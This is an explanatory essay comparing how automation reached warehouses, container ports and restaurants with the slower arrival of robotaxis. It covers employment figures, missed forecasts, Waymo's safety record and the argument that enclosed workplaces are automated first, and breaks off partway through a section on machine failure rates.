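# Automation of warehouses, ports and restaurants compared with robotaxis: what came first and what it did to work

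## The work in question, and what it means to be automated first

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It has a long history in warehouses, container ports and restaurants. In the 2010s, progress in machine learning, a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules, led many forecasters to expect that driving would be the first large occupation to be automated. But robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, arrived years later than their developers had promised. Meanwhile, machines took over parts of the work of storing goods, moving containers and taking restaurant orders. The three common explanations for this order are the difficulty of the skill, the workplace, and cost together with workers' bargaining power. Testing them requires knowing how many people do each kind of work and what would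 count as automating it.

### The four kinds of work

Warehouse workers unload goods, store them, take single items out of storage to fill orders (called picking), pack them and ship them. The US warehousing and storage industry employed 1,836,400 people in November 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. This industry category covers businesses that store goods without selling them, so it excludes the stockroom behind a shop. Stock clerks and order fillers held 457,740 of the industry's jobs in 2025, and labourers who move goods by hand held 433,060. Another 286,750 people operated industrial trucks and tractors, mostly forklifts. This last group is relevant to a comparison with robotaxis because they also drive for a living, though on their employer's premises.

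Container handling employs far fewer people, and they are harder to count. At a terminal, cranes lift containers off ships, vehicles carry them to a yard, and other cranes stack them there before trucks or trains take them away. The nearest official US series, *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 106,400 jobs in 2025 in "support activities for water transportation", a category much wider than dock work. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics broke the category down by occupation in May 2022, it found 93,970 employees, of whom 28,830 moved materials and 20,120 crewed ships and boats. The rest included managers, clerks and mechanics. Only 5,680 of all employees in the category were crane operators, and that estimate has a wide margin of error.

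So the people who physically move cargo in US ports probably number in the tens of thousands. That fits the Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report*, which puts the West Coast port employers' workforce at nearly 16,000 registered members of the dockworkers' union, plus thousands of part-timers. The broad federal series has hardly changed since 1987, when it stood at 99,500, but it is a poor guide to what has happened to dockworkers because a rise in one of its occupations could easily hide a fall in another.

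Restaurants employ far more people. Food services and drinking places, which include bars, had 12,383,700 workers in October 2026 by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary count, or about one US payroll job in thirteen. The bureau's next monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), reported little or no change in any major industry in November, so the October figure should still be close. One per cent of restaurant workers is more people than the whole port category, so a machine that changed a small fraction of restaurant jobs would affect more workers than one that eliminated every port job.

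Official numbers are least satisfactory for passenger drivers. The payroll survey shows 497,600 people in transit and ground passenger transportation in October 2026, but this includes bus companies and leaves out the self-employed. A better starting point is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*, which lists 455,700 jobs across the three occupations in 2025. Taxi drivers, which the bureau defines to include ride-hailing drivers, held 204,200 of them.

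Of those taxi and ride-hailing drivers, 86 per cent, or roughly 175,000 people, were self-employed and so appear on no company's payroll. The bureau's median wage for taxi drivers in May 2025, $42,100, comes from a survey of employers, so it leaves them out and covers only the small minority who are employees. The count of jobs also doesn't record hours. Someone who drives sixty hours a week and someone who drives on Friday nights each count as one job, though the survey may miss the second person.

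There seems to be no reliable world total, using matching definitions, for any of the four. The best available regional figure for ports comes from a 2013 study for the European Commission, which counted around 110,000 port workers, spread over some 2,200 port operators, in the 22 EU member states that had seaports. Even that count included some warehousing and logistics work on port land.

### Tasks, jobs and workplaces

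A task is one piece of work, such as moving a shelf or stacking a container. A job is the set of tasks that one person is paid to do. Machines generally take over individual tasks, and what then happens to the job depends on which other tasks it includes. The bureau's description of taxi driving, for example, begins with driving but also includes loading luggage, working a wheelchair lift, checking the vehicle for faults, cleaning it inside and out, collecting the fare and recording mileage. A car that drives itself does the largest of these tasks, but somebody still has to clean it.

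Automation is usually partial, with machines doing some tasks of a job or a site and people doing the rest or stepping in when a machine fails. At ports, the term "semi-automated" has more than one meaning. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls a piece of equipment semi-automated if a person, on board or at a remote desk, guides the container through the last few inches. CBS News calls a whole terminal semi-automated if machines stack the containers but people drive the vehicles that bring them from the ship. A terminal could therefore be semi-automated by CBS's definition even if every stacking crane in it was fully automated by GAO's. Both uses describe partial automation, but they differ in which tasks are left to people.

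An enclosed workplace is a site where one operator controls access, layout and routines and can change them to suit machines. A warehouse is a clear example, because its owner can level the floor, fence off an aisle and keep people out of it. Much of a container terminal is also enclosed, though outside trucks come and go. A restaurant's kitchen is enclosed, but its dining room is not, because the operator has little control over what customers do there.

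Public roads are at the other extreme, so developers of automated vehicles limit where and when the vehicles run. A vehicle's operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to work. For example, it might be forty square miles of a city, excluding motorways and snow. A company can shrink or widen its operating domain, but it cannot rebuild the streets or tell other drivers what to do, whereas a warehouse owner can change the building's layout and direct the people who work there.

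SAE International, an engineering standards body, also uses operating domains to define its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the car may steer, brake and keep its distance, but a person in the driver's seat must always watch the road. This counts as driver assistance even if the person rarely touches the wheel. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the person must take over on request. At Level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over within the car's operating domain, and the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Level 5 would have no limits on the domain. Robotaxis are Level 4, though they may still depend on remote assistance, help from a person elsewhere when the car cannot decide what to do.

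The scale mostly describes who is responsible for watching the road, although people often read it as a series of stages that each car has to pass through. A Level 2 system on sale to the public may work on far more roads than a Level 4 robotaxi, but it doesn't replace the driver, because a person must still watch the road.

### What machine learning adds to older automation

GAO defines automation broadly, as technology that reduces human involvement in a physical or mental process. The definition does not require the machine to learn, and many useful machines do not. A port gate can read a radio tag on a truck and look up the number in a database. A yard crane can fetch a container without recognising it, because the terminal's software assigned the container a place and recorded it. Some warehouse vehicles navigate by markers on the floor. In each case, engineers have arranged the surroundings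 so that the machine has to handle only situations they wrote rules for.

Engineers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can write rules for. If a robot arm has to take a toothbrush, a bag of rice and a soft toy out of the same bin, no programmer could describe how each of them looks from every angle, half buried under the others. Engineers instead collect many examples labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the software until its answers match. If this works, the software can also handle items that were not among the examples. The same approach lets a computer recognise a spoken order in a noisy drive-through lane, or a car estimate whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Learned software sometimes makes mistakes that are hard to foresee, which may mean a dropped item in a warehouse or a death on a road, so its owner has to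 decide what happens when it is wrong.

The two kinds of automation can serve the same task. *Automation beyond the factory*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, compared the self-checkout kiosks of grocery stores and restaurants with Amazon Go, a shop without cashiers that Amazon had just announced. At a kiosk, the customer does the work of identifying each item by entering or scanning it, so the machine needs only a price list. Amazon Go was to use cameras, other sensors and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) to work out what each customer had taken from the shelves. Such a system might at first cost more than the cashiers, according to the commentary.

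Much of the automation in ports and warehouses is of the older kind. GAO divides port technology into process automation, which is software and sensors that track, schedule or check in containers without moving them, and equipment automation, which is cranes and vehicles that move containers without a driver on board. Terminals tend to begin with simple process automation such as automated gates, because these can use existing infrastructure and need little capital. They usually add automated cranes next, at much greater cost, and artificial intelligence for planning and optimising the whole operation last. The line between old and new is not always clear, since software that reads container numbers from camera images may use either fixed templates or a learned model.

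Progress in AI does not fully explain which work machines take over. Where automation relies on fixed rules and known positions, better learning software cannot be the main reason for it, so the explanation must lie in the site, the money or the labour relations. The most striking example is the shipping container, a standard steel box with no software. Talley's *Port Dockworkers* names containerisation as one cause of the steep decline in dock jobs in the later twentieth century.

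### Four meanings of "first"

To say that one kind of work was automated before another can mean at least four things:

1. Somebody demonstrated a machine doing the work earlier.
2. The machine went into routine paid use earlier.
3. Machines came to handle a large share of the work earlier.
4. Employment or pay in the occupation changed measurably earlier because of the machines.

The order can change depending on whether "first" means first demonstrated, first in routine paid use, or first to do a large share of the work. Trucking was ahead by a couple of months in demonstrations: the start-up Otto sent a self-driving truck down a Colorado highway with 50,000 cans of beer in October 2016, and Amazon announced its shop without cashiers that December. The shop was ahead by about seven years in routine paid use. Amazon opened it to the public in January 2018, whereas Aurora, another developer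 of self-driving trucks, began regular freight runs in Texas without a driver only in 2025. Ordinary checkout kiosks were well ahead of both in the share of the work they did.

Employment does not necessarily fall when machines take over a large share of the work. Brookings gives the example of cash machines, which took over deposits and withdrawals while the number of bank tellers rose. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches. Estimates of the share of work done by machines can also mislead. GAO found process automation at all ten of the largest US container ports and equipment automation at four, but it counted a port if even one terminal used the technology. The count is good evidence that automation is in routine use, but weak evidence of how many containers the machines move.

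Changes in employment are the hardest to establish, because machines are rarely the only thing that changes. Talley attributes the loss of dock jobs to privatisation and new forms of port ownership as well as to containers, and reports that dock jobs at the major French ports fell by 66 per cent after a reform of work rules in 1992. Changes in drivers' work are also hard to measure because most drivers are self-employed. If a driver lost a third of their fares to robotaxis, payroll statistics would not record the lost income, and a count of jobs would still include that driver.

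## The forecast that driving would go first, and why its dates passed

### Why driving looked like the obvious candidate

People had good reasons to expect machine learning to take over driving before other manual work. Driving is close to a single skill, and millions of people are paid to do it. In 2015, the US Department of Commerce counted 3.8 million Americans whose main job was driving people or goods. Software that could drive one truck could drive nearly all of them, and copying it would cost almost nothing, whereas a robot that packs boxes in one warehouse may be useless in the next. The wages at stake were also large. About 1.8 million Americans drove heavy trucks at a median wage of roughly $40,000, or something like $70 billion a year in total.

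Driving also produces its own training data. A car fitted with cameras records both the road and how a competent driver responds to it, and Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Nobody had a comparable record of people picking items out of bins by hand.

The most serious argument for self-driving cars was that they could prevent deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the yearly toll of US crashes at roughly 32,000 people killed and more than two million injured, with economic and social costs above $800 billion. Drunkenness played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 per cent, and computers don't get drunk or distracted. Self-driving cars that prevented only one fatal crash in ten would save about 3,000 lives a year.

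The remaining doubt was that driving might be too hard to automate. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task programmers would struggle to write rules for. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and within two years its cars were making such turns in California. By the end of 2015 the cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal, although a trained operator nearly always sat behind the wheel. After that much progress in six years, another five seemed enough to finish the work.

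People who forecast that driving would be automated first assumed that the difficulty of a skill determines how soon machines take it over. They also assumed that once software could drive, the rest would follow quickly.

### The forecasts and their dates

Executives and analysts were willing to name years:

- In December 2015 Wang Jing, who ran the self-driving unit of the Chinese search company Baidu, said its cars would be in commercial use within three years and in mass production within five.
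- BI Intelligence, the research arm of the news site Business Insider, forecast in 2016 that there would be 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.
- In August 2016 Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in ride services in high volume by 2021.
- John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.
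- Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Forecasts about jobs followed from the forecasts about vehicles. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that if driverless trucks were adopted rapidly, up to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million professional drivers expected in the United States and Europe could be redundant by 2030. Andrew Yang, then starting his US presidential campaign, told the New York Times in February 2018 that a million truck drivers would be out of work within a few years.

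In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty such forecasts by major executives, which he had gathered in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

The forecast of 10 million cars is more reasonable than it sounds, because BI Intelligence counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited involvement from the driver. That definition includes what SAE calls driver assistance, and carmakers did sell millions of such cars. People who quoted the number often left out the definition. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was much further from what happened. The largest US robotaxi service is Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. In January 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimated that 3,067 vehicles carried Waymo's current driving system.

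### Rare events and other people

Google's early miles had shown that a computer could handle ordinary traffic. Much of the remaining work was in handling thousands of different rare situations that engineers could not list in advance. Suppose a particular arrangement of cones and hand signals turns up once in 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives 1.3 million miles in six years will meet it about 13 times, usually with a person ready to take the wheel. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter with no one at the wheel will meet it 500 times a quarter and must respond sensibly each time.

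There is good evidence for this cause, because it is still producing incidents. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and by nightfall stationary Waymos were blocking intersections. The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to a company statement quoted by Brooks, they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. The fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo had not prepared adequately for so many at once, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

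Roadworks have given Waymo more lasting trouble. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, another had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, made corrections, and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The company had therefore known of the weakness for months and had every reason to fix it, but had not managed to.

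A related difficulty is predicting what other road users will do. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than fifty years, said in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, written around 2021, that the main lesson developers had learned was how complex driving is. Shladover included in that complexity the need to anticipate the actions of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. A car that waits until it is certain will never join a busy road, so it has to act on predictions about people who are also trying to predict what it will do.

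As an example, Brooks describes a delivery truck parked facing uphill on the steep San Francisco street where he lives, with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it backed off. He thought any human driver would have understood that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The car eventually did turn round, and Brooks inferred that a remote operator had told it to.

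Developers clearly found prediction hard, but we can only infer how many years it delayed them, because no company has published a breakdown of its delays. Crash records suggest that they have largely solved the most dangerous part of the problem. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and a striking number involved serious mistakes by the other driver. The remaining problem seems to be more one of understanding a scene. The cars are good at avoiding collisions but less good at recognizing that a road is closed or that a man is unloading a pallet.

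### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even a company whose car drove well could not quickly prove it, because road deaths are rare per mile driven. If human drivers are involved in r deaths per mile and a driverless fleet is equally deadly, the fleet's chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost the same as e^(−rn) when r is very small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet does better, the company needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn must be about 3, so the fleet needs to drive about 3/r miles without a death.

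Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and Google had 55 test cars at the time.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the fleet's death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the owner would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars.

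Developers therefore needed large fleets on public roads to collect the miles, but they needed the miles to justify large fleets. Measuring injuries instead of deaths partly solves this problem because injuries are much more common. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, the same formula requires only about 4 million injury-free miles.

No US regulator ever required 275 million miles of driving, so that figure cannot have directly delayed anyone's permit. Shladover called safety assurance the dominant technical challenge, and a reasonable inference about firms' motives is that they expanded slowly partly because they could not rule out that their cars were deadlier than human drivers.

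In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. Nobody would build such a car without a great deal of prior safety work, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The objection is right but of limited help, because the same researcher concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on how much confidence one started with.

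Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about the current one. If this objection were applied strictly, the count of miles would restart with every major release, and no fleet would ever meet the standard.

### Waymo's record against that standard

Ten years after the RAND report, one company has driven the report's 275 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat up to the end of June 2026. Its *From the road* (2026) gives a total of a little over 220 million at the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed 275 million in July.

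It has not done so without a death. A Texas law firm's tally, Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos up to August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them:

- In San Francisco in January 2025 a speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, found from federal records that this was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat.
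- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then hit the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026 a car hit a man on foot and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

Two of these deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate, but with so few deaths the true rate could be as high as 2.3 at 95 per cent confidence. Leaving out both crashes because other drivers started them lowers the upper limit to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. But this favours Waymo, because the human rate includes deaths for which the other driver was to blame.

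The number of miles needed also depends on the human death rate used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, and at that rate a fleet needs only about 224 million miles without a death. Both figures are national and include motorways and country roads, where Waymo has done little or no driving. They also divide deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a driverless fleet's rate counts every death in any crash it is involved in, which makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and one more death could noticeably change the figures. In November 2026 a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

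The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 95 per cent fewer. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's count may be slightly low, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Crashes with any reported injury are down by 82 per cent. The reduction is 97 per cent for single-vehicle crashes and 96 per cent for collisions at intersections, but only 48 per cent for rear-end collisions, which a careful driver in the front car can't always prevent.

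Waymo produced those figures about itself. The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Robotaxi companies have had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. To make the two comparable, the three researchers read the written account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. The judgement is subjective, but at least two of the three had to agree on each case. They found that 22 per cent of the 736 incidents met this standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 91 per cent fewer in which they ran into the back of another vehicle.

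The two analyses differ most over Austin, where Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 4 per cent higher, though from a small sample. They also differ widely over San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and IIHS gives 35 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. Part of the gap is because IIHS also counts crashes that only damaged vehicles. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and prone to crashes, while IIHS uses an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is defensible, since a taxi fleet spends its time in busy districts, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on it.

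The IIHS study also covers only about 50 million driverless miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's present total, and says that reading every report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow. A newer study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026), compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company that reports crashes. However, it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do. Its results fit the earlier findings of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

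Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers overall. The reduction was 90 per cent against people driving recent models, which counters the complaint that Waymo compares its new cars with everyone's old ones.

It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's comparisons all exclude freeways, and it did not open freeway rides to passengers in California until November 2025. None of its cities gets much snow. The good record therefore doesn't cover the roads affected by the freeway ban. It also can't be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate an injury rate.

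### Crashes, permits and withdrawals

Two of Waymo's main rivals, Uber and Cruise, left the field after crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020. Teoh and colleagues write that the Tempe crash and a later one involving Cruise were enough to shut the programmes down.

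The crash damaged Uber's self-driving programme and set it back most of a year, but that it caused the sale of the unit is an inference, and Uber's finances explain the timing better. The company was testing on public roads again by the end of 2018, and in 2019 investors led by Toyota and SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into the unit. By the time of the sale, the pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's rides, and its managers had promised shareholders a profit. They wanted to be rid of the unit badly enough to invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

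Brooks credits Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, with the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco, open to anyone who downloaded its app. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had at first failed to show them the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere.

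GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The loss of Cruise's permits is on public record. The crash probably also led GM to withdraw fourteen months later, but that is less certain, because a company with healthy finances could have kept a damaged service going. Cruise's cars may also have driven worse than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported incidents serious enough for the police, against 18 or 19 per cent for other companies. That suggests a problem, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

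All of a company's robotaxis run on the same software, so a fault in one is presumably a fault in all. A regulator who loses confidence can stop the whole fleet in an afternoon, whereas a human driver who causes a terrible crash may lose a licence without affecting other drivers. A mistake on a public road can also kill a stranger, which is one reason companies can use less reliable machines in enclosed workplaces.

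In 2016 Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, promised fully autonomous vehicles in high volume by 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they had jointly funded, without the kind of crash that had preceded other withdrawals. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

### One city at a time, in expensive cars

The argument that a company could copy its software at almost no cost was correct but incomplete, because each city also needs detailed maps, a depot, staff, training for the fire brigade and a period of testing. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. In Dallas, according to an August post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened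 to everyone six months later. It was still testing at the airport and had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

This cause is well documented because the companies announce each step, and it accounts for much of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. Zimmer and Musk wrote as though a working system would be everywhere almost at once. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, but after four years of that growth its service still covered only a handful of cities.

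The vehicles were expensive too. In the mid-2010s a top lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, cost about $75,000, more than most of the cars it might have been fitted to. Shladover wrote in Scientific American that sensors and computing would keep automated vehicles costly for the foreseeable future, and that this favoured fleets, because a taxi can earn money all day while a private car is idle for most of it. The expense therefore undermined forecasts of self-driving family cars the most. Tesla tried to avoid it by relying on cameras, but at the end of 2025, according to Brooks, its paying passengers in Austin still travelled with an employee in the front seat. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) maintains that cameras alone are not enough, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view.

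Sensors were expensive, but it is less clear that their price delayed robotaxi fleets, as distinct from private cars. Waymo had a very rich parent company and raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. With that backing, it could have bought more cars sooner if it had thought they were ready.

### The people who made the forecasts

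Many of the boldest dates came from people with a financial interest in being believed. Lyft was competing with Uber for investors' money when Zimmer wrote his essay. Musk spoke of a million robotaxis at a Tesla event for investors, and less than two weeks later the company sought to raise more than $2 billion. A forecast of imminent automation makes a loss-making taxi company more attractive to investors, because it suggests the company could become a monopoly with no wages to pay.

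This motive probably affected what executives said in public, but there is no direct evidence that they disbelieved their own forecasts. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise, which suggests that its belief was sincere. People with no cars to sell were also wrong, including Yang and the analysts at BI Intelligence. Shladover notes that by 2018 the chief executives of Waymo, GM, Ford and Aurora had begun to talk down their earlier optimism. A mixture of honest overconfidence and selective publicity fits these facts better than deception does. Executives who doubted that 2020 was possible had less reason to give interviews about it.

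### Brooks's own predictions, and the defence of the forecasters

On 1 January 2018, with the excitement near its height, Brooks published dated predictions, most in the form "no earlier than", and promised to score them every year until 2050. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, and 2032 for a service that would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a restricted area.

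In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been slightly too optimistic. He thought his prediction about 50 cities would probably hold. Waymo was operating in five cities and had promised five more during 2026, so it would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Brooks's scoring of his prediction for 2032 is open to challenge. He admits that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count this as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely and a Waymo will stop in fewer places than a human driver would. Whether a car that gets remote help is driverless depends on the definition. If a robotaxi only has to operate without a driver on board, Brooks was far too pessimistic on this point.

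The form of Brooks's predictions also helped him. "No earlier than 2028" could be wrong only if something happened sooner, so a decade of slow progress was bound to make him look better than the executives who had promised to deliver by 2020. Still, the main question in 2018 was whether robotaxis would be commonplace within two or three years, and Brooks correctly predicted that they would not be.

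Defenders of the forecasters reply that the forecasts had the right direction, even though the dates were wrong. They are largely right. A sceptic who thought in 2016 that cars would never carry passengers through San Francisco without a driver was mistaken, and by November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. The saving of lives that Kalra and Paddock hoped for is also starting to look plausible, at least on city streets.

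But the forecasts covered the scale and timing of the change as well as its direction. Zimmer predicted the end of private car ownership in major cities, and Yang predicted mass unemployment among truckers. Robotaxis instead arrived as a taxi service in selected cities. People also made decisions based on the predicted dates. A twenty-year-old who decided against truck driving in 2016 because the job was expected to vanish soon gave up ten years of trucking wages for a reason that turned out to be false. A forecast that is wrong only about timing still gives the wrong answer to the question of which work machines took over first.

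The more cautious experts also misjudged the order. Around 2021 Shladover expected long-haul trucks and small delivery vehicles to lead, because freeways are simpler than city streets and delivery vehicles have no passengers to get impatient. Robotaxis came first instead, and Aurora began regular driverless freight runs only in 2025, five years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Waymo's trouble with roadworks on freeways suggests one reason. Freeways have fewer kinds of hazard, but vehicles meet them at 65 miles an hour, and a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a taxi.

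## The view that enclosed workplaces are automated first

People who expected driving to be automated first were ranking work by how hard the skill is to build into a machine. Another view ranks work by where people do it. Robots have long fitted windscreens to new cars on assembly lines, but when a stone cracks one, a technician usually replaces it. Both tasks put the same pane of glass in the same frame, but in the factory every car arrives in the same position with a clean frame, while the technician has to deal with whatever rust, old glue and broken glass each car has.

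By the same reasoning, warehouses, container terminals and kitchens should get useful machines before public roads do. The argument has four premises:

1. The operator of an enclosed workplace can remove variety by rebuilding the site.
2. A machine that stops there does little harm.
3. One owner decides what to change.
4. A person nearby can fix failures.

If these hold, a machine in an enclosed workplace will meet fewer kinds of situation and can be allowed to fail more often in them. Less capable machines therefore become useful there sooner, though they may still cost more than the people who do the work now.

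### McKinsey's category and Brooks's conditions

In December 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, listed physical work in predictable environments among the activities most open to automation. The extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages* gives operating machinery and preparing fast food as examples. McKinsey was judging technical feasibility and did not say which sector would change first. It estimated that machines could take over between almost none and 30 per cent of the world's working hours by 2030, a range so wide that the estimate is unlikely to be wrong. The category is more useful than the estimate, although it does not define what makes an environment predictable.

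Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who scored the executives' forecasts about driverless cars, has spent decades building robots for sale. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Brooks (2021) wrote that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or has very minor consequences if it fails. Both conditions are easier to meet in a warehouse than on a street.

In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later contrasted the closed world of chess, where no unexpected piece can appear on the board, with the open world of roads, where cars can meet blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. He thinks developers will need decades to find and fix all the special cases, and he advises controlling where people use an AI system. Brooks was writing about AI in general, so applying his argument to warehouses and taxis is an inference, though a small one.

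### How often a machine can afford to fail

Suppose, for illustration, that a picking arm makes 600 picks an hour and fails once in 1,000. It would need help every 100 minutes on average. If each fix takes two minutes, one worker could in principle attend up to 50 arms.

In practice the worker could look after fewer arms, because failures sometimes coincide. If failures come at random and the fixes vary in length around the two-minute average, a standard queueing formula gives about five of the 50 arms out of action at any moment. With 30 arms, the number falls to just over one, and the worker is busy a little under 60 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. Failures with a shared cause are much worse, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

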